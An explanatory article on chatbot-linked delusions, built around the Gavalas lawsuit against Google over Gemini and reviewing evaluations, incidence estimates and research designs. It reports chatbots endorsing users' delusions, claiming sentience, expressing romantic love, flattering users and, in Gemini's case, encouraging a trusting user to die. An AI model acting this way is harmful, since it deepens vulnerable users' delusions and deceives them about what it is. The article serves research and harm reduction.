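Another weakness of crisis referrals is that the user has to leave the conversation and call a stranger. Gavalas had told Gemini he was terrified, so he may have been open to help at that point. But the chatbot that gave him the hotline number had also been encouraging him to die, and because he trusted it as his wife, he had little reason to choose the hotline over it.

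Gemini also tried at times to end the conversation, Jargon reports. But a user can keep writing after a chatbot says goodbye unless the software stops accepting messages. Gavalas did so at least once, according to Google's court filing.

### Do longer conversations make chatbots less safe?

Early tests were too short to show what happens over weeks of conversation. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, the 2025 test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.26 out of 2 for amplifying delusions, Au Yeung and colleagues simulated a user's entire descent into delusion in twelve user messages. The simulated user expresses early delusional ideas in messages 4 to 6. By messages 7 to 9, the beliefs are becoming fixed and the chatbot is the user's only confidant. If Gavalas wrote half the messages in the log, he sent about five times as many messages on an average day as the simulated user sent in the whole conversation.

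Nicholls and colleagues looked at conversation history more directly in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), giving five models earlier messages from a single simulated conversation and coding 200 test items by hand. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits them with showing that accumulated history affects models differently. Gavalas's delusion was mainly about the AI, but their simulated user had no delusions about the AI itself, as that paper points out.

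The *DelusionEval* team, which includes several of the researchers who analysed the 19 chat logs, used real conversations. From the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions, they selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages. The test worked as follows:

1. A new model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply.
2. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. There were 16 behaviours in all.
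3. The researchers discarded the reply and went back to the real log for the next message, so a model's mistakes did not build up during the test.

They then gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, more of the conversation before each stretch. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Moore and colleagues found that a longer chat history made a model's replies worse, even after adjusting for how often the earlier chatbot had shown the same kind of behaviour. The adjustment matters because a longer history might have this effect simply by containing more bad replies to copy. With 100 extra messages, romantic and other relationship behaviour rose by about 6 percentage points and delusional content by about 4, while replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4.

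Conversation length itself therefore seems to matter, at least for this model. The result probably understates what can happen over several weeks, since 350 messages is only about three days of the Gavalas log. But this test used GPT-5.4, not Gemini, and other models may do better or worse.

### How do newer models compare?

The table shows part of the *DelusionEval* results for the main 20-message test. Each figure is the percentage of replies that showed the behaviour. The researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had shown it, so rates in everyday use would be much lower. A high figure is good only in the last column.

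| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, retested | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
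| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Gavalas used, endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4 did in the same conversations. In stretches chosen because the original chatbot had helped with violence, 13.2% of Gemini's replies also did so, second only to Grok 4.20's 14.9%. These results can't show how Gemini behaved with Gavalas, which is recorded in the log, but they make the messages in the complaint less surprising.

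The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was just as likely to express romantic interest and only slightly less likely to present itself as sentient. The newer model might therefore say less about federal agents to someone in Gavalas's position, but still say it loves them.

Newer or larger models are not always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo (36.7% against 18.5%), though the behaviour almost disappeared in GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference to GPT-5.4.

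The retested GPT-4o behaved much better than the original chatbots, although most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. Some improvement was inevitable, because the researchers had picked parts of the conversations where the original replies were bad. They also suspect that the real products had features missing from the test, such as memory and hidden company instructions. If so, the results may make some chatbots look safer than they are in use. The models had to continue conversations that other chatbots had already led astray, and they might never have reached that point on their own. The test does not cover the newest models as of December 2026.

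### Recognising distress without acting on it

The 38 flags suggest that Google's systems detected something wrong in Gavalas's conversations. *Lost in Delusion*, a June 2026 study by Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, suggests that chatbots can have a similar problem. The study used 30 imaginary users, created from features of 40 reported cases, and put each one through two versions of a conversation. The user was equally distressed in both versions, but in one was also deluded, for instance believing that self-harm served a spiritual purpose.

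The researchers ran 4,200 conversations with six models, each lasting 16 turns. In the last four turns, the user revealed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone else. Another model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human readers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B, a downloadable model, did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models in 53% to 61%. The two safest models also suggested help more often when the user was deluded, so a delusion does not have to make a chatbot less careful.

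The weaker models could recognise distress. When the researchers told them to assess it, all the models rated the user as moderately distressed in at least 88% of the final turns, whether or not the user was deluded. But one of them, OLMo-3-7B, directed deluded users towards help in only 8.3% of those turns, compared with 37.2% for users who were distressed but not deluded.

One possible reason is what Aquilina and colleagues call "narrative debt": each time a chatbot accepts part of a story, it becomes harder for it to step outside the story later. In the delusional conversations they studied, models that had gone along with the user's premise for several turns in a row were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). Narrative debt is a hypothesis based on a correlation. It fits the Gavalas log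 well, since Gemini had accepted weeks of the story by October, but the study did not include any Gemini models.

The study also tested some simple remedies on the four weaker models:

- Telling the model to assess the user's distress before replying made it less likely to help with something harmful, but this benefit disappeared when the user was deluded.
- Telling the model to check for a delusion and then write itself advice on how to respond was the only remedy that significantly reduced its confirmation of delusions. The check was unreliable, though. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly detected delusions in 62% of the turns from users who had none.
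- Having the model summarise the conversation before each reply made it less likely to suggest help. This is a bad sign for products that carry summaries of old chats into new ones, though the researchers did not test such a product.

Another approach is to track the user across the whole conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusional language escalated much less when the chatbot's replies took into account a running score of how delusional the user's language had become. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* describes a problem in which every reply looks harmless but the conversation as a whole shows someone becoming psychotic. A running score could help with this problem, which a system that checks one message at a time could easily miss.

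### Google's changes to Gemini

Google announced new safeguards in April 2026, about a month after Joel Gavalas sued. According to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, Gemini would direct users to a hotline when a conversation suggested a possible suicide or self-harm crisis. Once a redesigned "Help is available" feature appeared, the option to contact a professional would stay visible for the rest of the conversation. Google also wrote that it had trained Gemini "not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs".

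The lasting help option addresses a weakness of ordinary referrals, which scroll out of view as the story continues. But the user can still ignore it, and it appears only after the system has recognised a crisis. Training Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs would probably have helped Gavalas more, because it could have taken effect in August, before he was in danger. But it is also harder to do. Google acknowledges in its guidelines that making Gemini follow its rules is "tricky", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

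Only tests of the updated product could show whether the April changes work. In March, before those changes, Google cited an evaluation of self-harm scenarios in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test, Angelo reported. *DelusionEval* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro discouraged self-harm only about half as often as GPT-5.4. But the researchers tested a preview version through Google's developer interface, so they could not see how the app's help feature affects users.

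Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics programme at Santa Clara University, told KQED that he wanted proof that chatbot developers use clinically validated guidelines. Jennifer King of Stanford said companies often fail to consult the people who study these problems, but Google wrote that clinical experts had helped develop the new feature.

Google could settle much of this by publishing its own data, such as how many users contact a hotline after seeing the help option and how many go straight back to the same story. Researchers at Stanford have called on AI companies to publish the results of safety experiments, whatever they show. They also want companies to share borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, because these could reveal early warning signs. Such data might show how often an account with 38 flags belongs to someone in danger.

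### What helped people recover

The best-known accounts of recovery are individual stories, and people who recovered are more likely to tell them. In several, the belief weakened when the person encountered a source that the original chatbot had not influenced. Allan Brooks gave up his belief after a response from Gemini, which had no access to his ChatGPT conversation, dismissed it. The man called James recognised his own situation in a newspaper article about Brooks.

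Outside help therefore does not always have to come from a person. But a fresh chat is unlikely to be enough for everyone, and it could fail if the user pastes the old story into it. Ms A, who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, needed hospital treatment and medication both times she became psychotic.

Early doubt does not always protect people. Micky Small, the writer who went to the beach to meet a soulmate, at first thought ChatGPT's claims about her past lives were "absolutely insane", according to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). The chatbot kept insisting and told her she was 42,000 years old. She spent two months caught up in the story in 2025, and OPB described her as still finding her way out in February 2026.

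Gavalas told Gemini about the missing truck. His father might have offered a different explanation if he had known about the mission, though nobody can say whether Jonathan would have believed him.

How a relative responds may also matter. Clinical guidance that Aquilina and colleagues cite recommends acknowledging a deluded person's distress without agreeing with the belief or bluntly attacking it. A father might say, "You sound frightened. I don't think anyone is following you, but I'll stay with you while we call a doctor." This can be difficult, as it was for the husband of the 70-year-old woman who fell for a fake musician, because the person may see a relative who warns them as an enemy of the relationship.

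## Do chatbots cause delusions, or shape an illness that would have come anyway?

Allan Brooks and the man called James both recovered with help from outside their original chats, which suggests that their chatbots had helped sustain their beliefs. It doesn't show that the chatbots started those beliefs, and nobody knows what would have happened to either man if he had never used one.

If Gemini caused Jonathan Gavalas's delusion, he would have stayed well that autumn without it, despite his divorce and the criminal charge. Nobody can observe this for one person, so researchers have to compare different people or different messages.

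### The rival positions

Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatry resident who co-wrote the report on Ms A, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. One of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not a cause, and heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom. Young adults at raised risk of psychosis report using chatbots more intensively than their peers, which is consistent with this explanation but also with chatbots harming them.

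The strongest claim is that a chatbot can start a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Søren Østergaard comes fairly close to claiming this, though mainly about people prone to psychosis. Ms A's doctors say her case shows that people with no history of psychosis can become delusional during immersive chatbot use, but "during" doesn't imply that the chatbot was the cause.

A more common view is that chatbots speed up or worsen an illness that is already on its way. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and usage habits combine with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. Hudon and Stip similarly describe chatbots as modifiers that may affect when a psychotic experience begins or what form it takes.

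Others emphasise that the pattern is old. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that patients in different decades have believed that radio, television or websites were sending them messages. On this view, the chatbot gives the delusion its subject matter, and without chatbots the patient would have had a delusion about something else. Carlbring and Andersson don't fully hold this view, though. They accept that chatbots, unlike books and films, can talk back, and so may more easily go along with a patient's delusion.

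These positions are partly compatible, because a chatbot could cause psychosis in someone who was already vulnerable, just as a peanut causes an allergic reaction only in someone with the allergy. Sarma told UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability. Even if he is right, chatbots could still be causing many episodes that would never have happened otherwise, since many vulnerable people never become psychotic.

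Different positions may also be true of different patients. Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt tried to sort their 28 cases of chatbot-linked psychosis by the chatbot's role. The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had become the object of the delusion in six. The team classified it as having triggered new symptoms only in the three previously healthy patients, and one case fit no category.

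This gives the "worsening" view the most support, but the category is broad. Most of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, so their existing symptoms may often have been recent. If a clinician noted that a man was already suspicious when he began asking ChatGPT about his neighbours, we still can't tell from the note whether the suspicion would have faded by itself.

### Does the user lead, or the chatbot?

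*The Dynamics of Delusion*, first posted in April 2026, tests part of this dispute on 390,447 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who had delusional episodes while using them. It compares two accounts. In the two-way account, user and chatbot push each other further into the false belief. In the one-way account, the chatbot echoes the user's delusions but does not influence what the user writes next.

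A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. It found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did. The researchers then built a statistical model in which every delusional message gives a push to later messages, and the push fades with each turn:

influence now = (influence before + new delusional messages) × e^(−λ)

The number λ sets how quickly the influence fades, and β sets how much the remaining influence raises the log-odds that the next message will be delusional. The model has a separate λ and β for each of four routes. In the table, a half-life is the number of turns for half the influence to disappear, counting only the turns of whoever is being influenced.

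| Route | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

In the model, when a typical user and chatbot have not yet written anything delusional, one delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%. The user's immediate effect is much larger, but it fades so fast that by the third turn the chatbot's effect on the user is larger.

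The largest average effect is that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, a rise of 1.09 in the log-odds, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional reply. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push. This complicates the usual explanation, sycophancy, because a chatbot that only flattered the user would drop the delusion as soon as the user did.

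To compare the two accounts, the team removed the route from chatbot to user and refitted the model, which then predicted the messages significantly worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom). This counts against the view that chatbots supply only content. But the statistic is so large partly because the users sent about 181,000 messages, enough to make even a weak link significant. The average rise of 0.38, which multiplies the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 1.5, is a better guide to the link's strength.

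### What the model cannot rule out

The method is a version of Granger causality, which tests whether one series of events helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Passing this test doesn't establish causation, since a falling barometer helps predict storms but doesn't cause them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say they could not run an experiment.

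Lost sleep could make a chatbot appear more influential in a chat log than it was. Suppose a man has been awake for two nights and his messages are becoming stranger, though none is yet strange enough to be labeled delusional. The chatbot picks up on the hints and states the delusion outright, and an hour later he states it himself. The model would count this as the chatbot's influence, although he might have developed the delusion without it.

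Some of the apparent influence from chatbot to user might also come from how the messages were labelled. The labelling model read each message together with the three before it, so a vague "yes, exactly" from the user could count as delusional because of the chatbot message it answered. The labels are also only moderately accurate. When the model marked a user's message as delusional, the majority of human readers agreed about two-thirds of the time.

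The study also tracks what people typed, and someone can type a delusional sentence without having become more convinced of it. All 19 participants had experienced a delusional episode and chosen to share their logs, so the study can't compare them with people who had similar conversations and stayed well.

The result therefore makes it more likely that chatbots prolong or deepen delusions, but does little to show that they start them. The researchers suggest a possibility in between, that a chatbot might turn an odd belief into an illness by repeatedly returning to it. Odd beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and whether they amount to an illness depends largely on how much a person thinks about them, how firmly he believes them and how much distress they cause. If a chatbot increased these, it would be hard to decide whether it had started an illness or worsened a quirk.

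### How many cases would there be anyway?

Some heavy chatbot users will become psychotic by coincidence, because so many people use chatbots. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 first-time cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, with an uncertainty range of 22.0 to 31.7. At that rate, a billion chatbot users would have about 270,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect.

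If one user in 20 chats for hours every day, and these heavy users are no more prone to psychosis than anyone else, about 13,000 of them would become psychotic each year by coincidence. Their families would find long chat logs full of strange ideas and would understandably blame the chatbot. The known cases of chatbot-linked delusion number in the hundreds, far fewer than coincidence alone could produce, so counting cases can't establish that chatbots cause any of them.

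By the same arithmetic, if heavy use doubled the risk for that one user in 20, there would be about 13,000 extra cases a year, a serious public-health problem. Yet the overall rate would rise only from 26.6 to 27.9 per 100,000, well inside the margin of error. Hospitals could easily miss that increase, so the absence of an obvious surge in psychosis offers little reassurance.

The pooled rate is rough. Rates in the individual studies varied about tenfold, and four-fifths of the studies came from Europe. National registers, which record everyone in a health system, gave higher rates for several disorders than studies that counted patients as they arrived at a clinic. Like the hospital figures from Tennessee, the pooled rate mostly leaves out people who never reach psychiatric care.

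### What OpenAI's figures can and cannot show

A much larger number often cited in this debate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time, that is about 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. One person can appear in several of these categories, so the percentages shouldn't be added together.

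Subtracting expected cases from observed ones gives a meaningless estimate of how many cases chatbots caused, because the result depends so much on whether the expected cases are counted over a week or a year. At the pooled rate, 800 million people would have about 213,000 first episodes a year, which is 347,000 fewer than OpenAI's figure of 560,000. But OpenAI's figure is for one week, in which the same people would have only about 4,100 first episodes, so the difference grows to 556,000.

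The two figures measure different things. Jongsma and colleagues counted people when they first became ill, while OpenAI counted everyone who showed signs that week, including people who had been ill for decades. A woman who is psychotic from January to June adds one to the yearly count of new cases but could appear in 26 of OpenAI's weekly counts.

The better comparison is with the number of people who are ill at any one time. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. If people with schizophrenia use ChatGPT as much as other people do, about 2.7 million of its users have the illness, which makes 560,000 look low. But many of them have few symptoms in a given week or don't mention them to a chatbot, so the low figure probably isn't evidence that ChatGPT protects anyone.

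False alarms could also make up much of the total. OpenAI explains that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. OpenAI gave no error rate for the estimate in its announcement, and Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has validated it.

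Bergson and colleagues seem to overstate the match when they write that their rate converges with OpenAI's figures. Their rate, 0.013%, is the share of mental-health patients whose notes, over more than three years, described a psychosis that a chatbot had made worse. The closest OpenAI figure, 0.01%, is a share of messages.

OpenAI's figures show that many people who may be psychotic or manic are talking to ChatGPT. A chatbot that handles these conversations badly could worsen hundreds of thousands of episodes, even if it caused none of them.

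### Is it a separate illness?

If chatbots do produce a distinctive kind of delusion, psychiatrists might want a diagnosis for it. Au Yeung and colleagues weighed up this idea in August 2026. Their case for a diagnosis is mostly practical:

- Doctors would be more alert to such cases, much as interest in problem gaming grew after the DSM listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study and the World Health Organization recognised gaming disorder in 2018.
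- Researchers would have shared criteria, so that two hospitals counting cases would be counting the same thing.
- Clinicians could develop specific treatments, such as exercises in checking a chatbot's claims against other sources.
- Patients might find it easier to have doctors and insurers take them seriously, and companies would find the problem harder to ignore.

They also argue on scientific grounds that, although people have long had delusions about machines, a machine that helps develop the delusion, message by message, may be new.

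But doctors can already describe these cases without a new name. They routinely record what was happening in a psychotic patient's life, and could include heavy chatbot use just as they would a divorce or a bereavement. The ICD-11 category "acute and transient psychotic disorder" may also suit people who become deluded suddenly and recover quickly.

Au Yeung and colleagues also warn about looping effects, in which a label changes the people it describes. Someone who reads about "AI psychosis" may reinterpret a bad month as an illness, or a chatbot may suggest the label to them. The definition would then have to broaden to cover the new cases. This seems a real risk given how much press coverage the subject gets.

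The practical arguments are good, but most don't require a diagnosis. A hospital can add a question about chatbots to its admission form now. Au Yeung and colleagues propose this as part of a "technological history" that covers how long and at what hours the patient chats, whether he has named the chatbot, and what happens when he stops using it.

Answers about what happens when people stop chatting could be the most informative. Psychiatrists already recognise drug-induced psychosis, and one sign of it is that the symptoms usually clear within about a month of stopping the drug. If people with chatbot-linked delusions reliably recovered when they stopped chatting and relapsed when they started again, the case for a separate illness would be much stronger. So far there are only scattered anecdotes, such as Ms A's relapse after she went back to ChatGPT, and too much else had changed at the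 same time to attribute her relapse to the chatbot.

Au Yeung and colleagues don't firmly take either side, and conclude that the argument over the name should not delay action. The current evidence seems to justify a working definition for research but not a formal diagnosis.

### Following people who are well

The most direct way to study cause would be to recruit people who are well, record how they use chatbots and see who develops delusions. Records are needed because people are bad at estimating their own use, and someone who has just been in hospital may remember the preceding months differently. The records would also help show whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first. If a man began sleeping badly in March and his chatbot use rose sharply in April, the chatbot did not start the problem.

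Such a study would have to be huge. Of 100,000 adults, about 27 would develop a psychotic disorder in a year. If 5,000 of them were heavy users, one or two of those users would be expected to develop one even if chatbots had no effect. Doubling the risk would raise that to about three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With five million adults and the same share of heavy users, doubling the risk would raise the number of cases among them from about 67 to 133, which would be a clear difference. Only a chatbot company or a very large health system has data on that many people.

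A cheaper option is to follow people whom clinics have already identified as at high risk of psychosis. About one in five of them becomes psychotic within two years, so a few hundred participants might be enough to find a large effect. But the results would be of little use for understanding people like Gavalas, whom nobody had identified as at risk.

Even in a large study, researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, such as loneliness and bad sleep, so a small difference in risk could always come from something they missed.

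### Before and after a new model

Changes to chatbots can help separate a chatbot's effect from its users' existing problems. When a company makes its chatbot more or less flattering overnight, the users are the same lonely or sleepless people as the day before. If the number of new cases then rises or falls, the change to the model is a more likely explanation than a change in the users.

The timing of reported cases suggests that chatbots may contribute to delusions. In the Human Line Project survey, Morrin and colleagues found that most reported harms began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

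Both findings are weak evidence that chatbots cause delusions. The survey opened in August 2025, people were most likely to report something recent, and only 86 of the 185 reports included a usable date. In Tennessee, as in Denmark, growing chatbot use and more attentive staff could explain the timing.

A change in the opposite direction might be a better test. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. If the earlier replies had been causing psychosis, fewer ChatGPT users should have become ill after the update, with no similar fall among people who used other chatbots or none.

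Even then, a single country might have too few cases to show an effect. Denmark has excellent registers and about 3.5 million people aged 18 to 64, so at the pooled rate it would have about 930 new cases a year. Chance alone moves a count like that up or down by about 30. A 5% change caused by chatbots would be 47 cases, too few to be confident that the change was real.

Companies could get much better evidence from their own records. They often release a new model to some users before others. If they chose the early group at random, they could compare signs of delusion in the two groups over the following weeks, which would be close to an experiment. This would add no risk beyond that of the release the company had already planned.

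### Experiments on milder beliefs

Researchers can ethically experiment on beliefs that do no harm. Two experiments from 2026 did this and seem at first to contradict each other.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their current guess and how confident they were, then received another set that obeyed the true rule. If a participant guessed "going up by two", one version of the chatbot chose a set that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. Another chose a set that didn't fit, such as 2-8-14. A third used sets from a random list, and a fourth was ordinary GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sets to choose.

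Only 5.9% of people who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets. Among people who used the version built to confirm their guesses, 8.4% found the rule, and their confidence rose by a similar amount to that of the ordinary chatbot's users. So people became surer of a wrong idea because the chatbot kept showing them examples that fitted it.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found nearly the opposite in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

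The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings, bringing the two camps closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The extra-sycophantic version weakened this benefit but did not make people significantly more extreme than those who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

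The experiments differ in what people could learn from the chatbot. In the decision tasks, it brought up facts and considerations the person had overlooked, and these outweighed the flattery. In the number game, its examples were the only new evidence, and they were badly chosen. Batista and Griffiths also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so their result shows that ordinary GPT-5.1 was a worse guide than random examples, but it might still have been better than no chatbot.

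The number game looks more like Gavalas's situation, since he relied on Gemini for nearly everything he knew about the robot, the agents and his wife. But he was in love and had weeks of conversation, while these participants had a few minutes and little at stake. An average can also hide rare but severe harm. If a chatbot helped most people think more clearly but made one in 10,000 deluded, an experiment with 1,500 people would probably include no one who became deluded.

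Longer experiments would help. Researchers could have volunteers use either an agreeable chatbot or one that disagrees when it should for a month, and track how sure the volunteers become of some harmless personal theory. The researchers would need to check on them often and withdraw anyone who lost sleep or became preoccupied.

### Studies already under way

Sarma and his colleagues at UCSF are inviting patients from the university's psychiatric clinics to share their chatbot logs, UCSF Magazine reports. They will work with Stanford researchers to compare the logs with the patients' medical records. Almost all earlier studies had only logs or only records, so this one could show for the first time whether delusional messages appear before or after doctors notice other symptoms. Sarma also hopes to find warning signs in the logs that companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's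 parents.

In London, Hamilton Morrin is leading a study of anonymised clinical records, described in South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*. His team will count how often the notes mention chatbots and examine which patients use them. It will also review the records of people with psychosis to see whether chatbot use appears linked to the start of their symptoms or to a later worsening. Like the Danish study, this one depends on what clinicians happened to write down.

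Au Yeung and colleagues want regulators to collect reports as well, perhaps by extending the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines. Such reports can reveal a problem early but don't show how many people used the product without harm. The scheme would at least accept a report from a relative about someone who had never seen a psychiatrist, whereas the studies in San Francisco and London include only patients.
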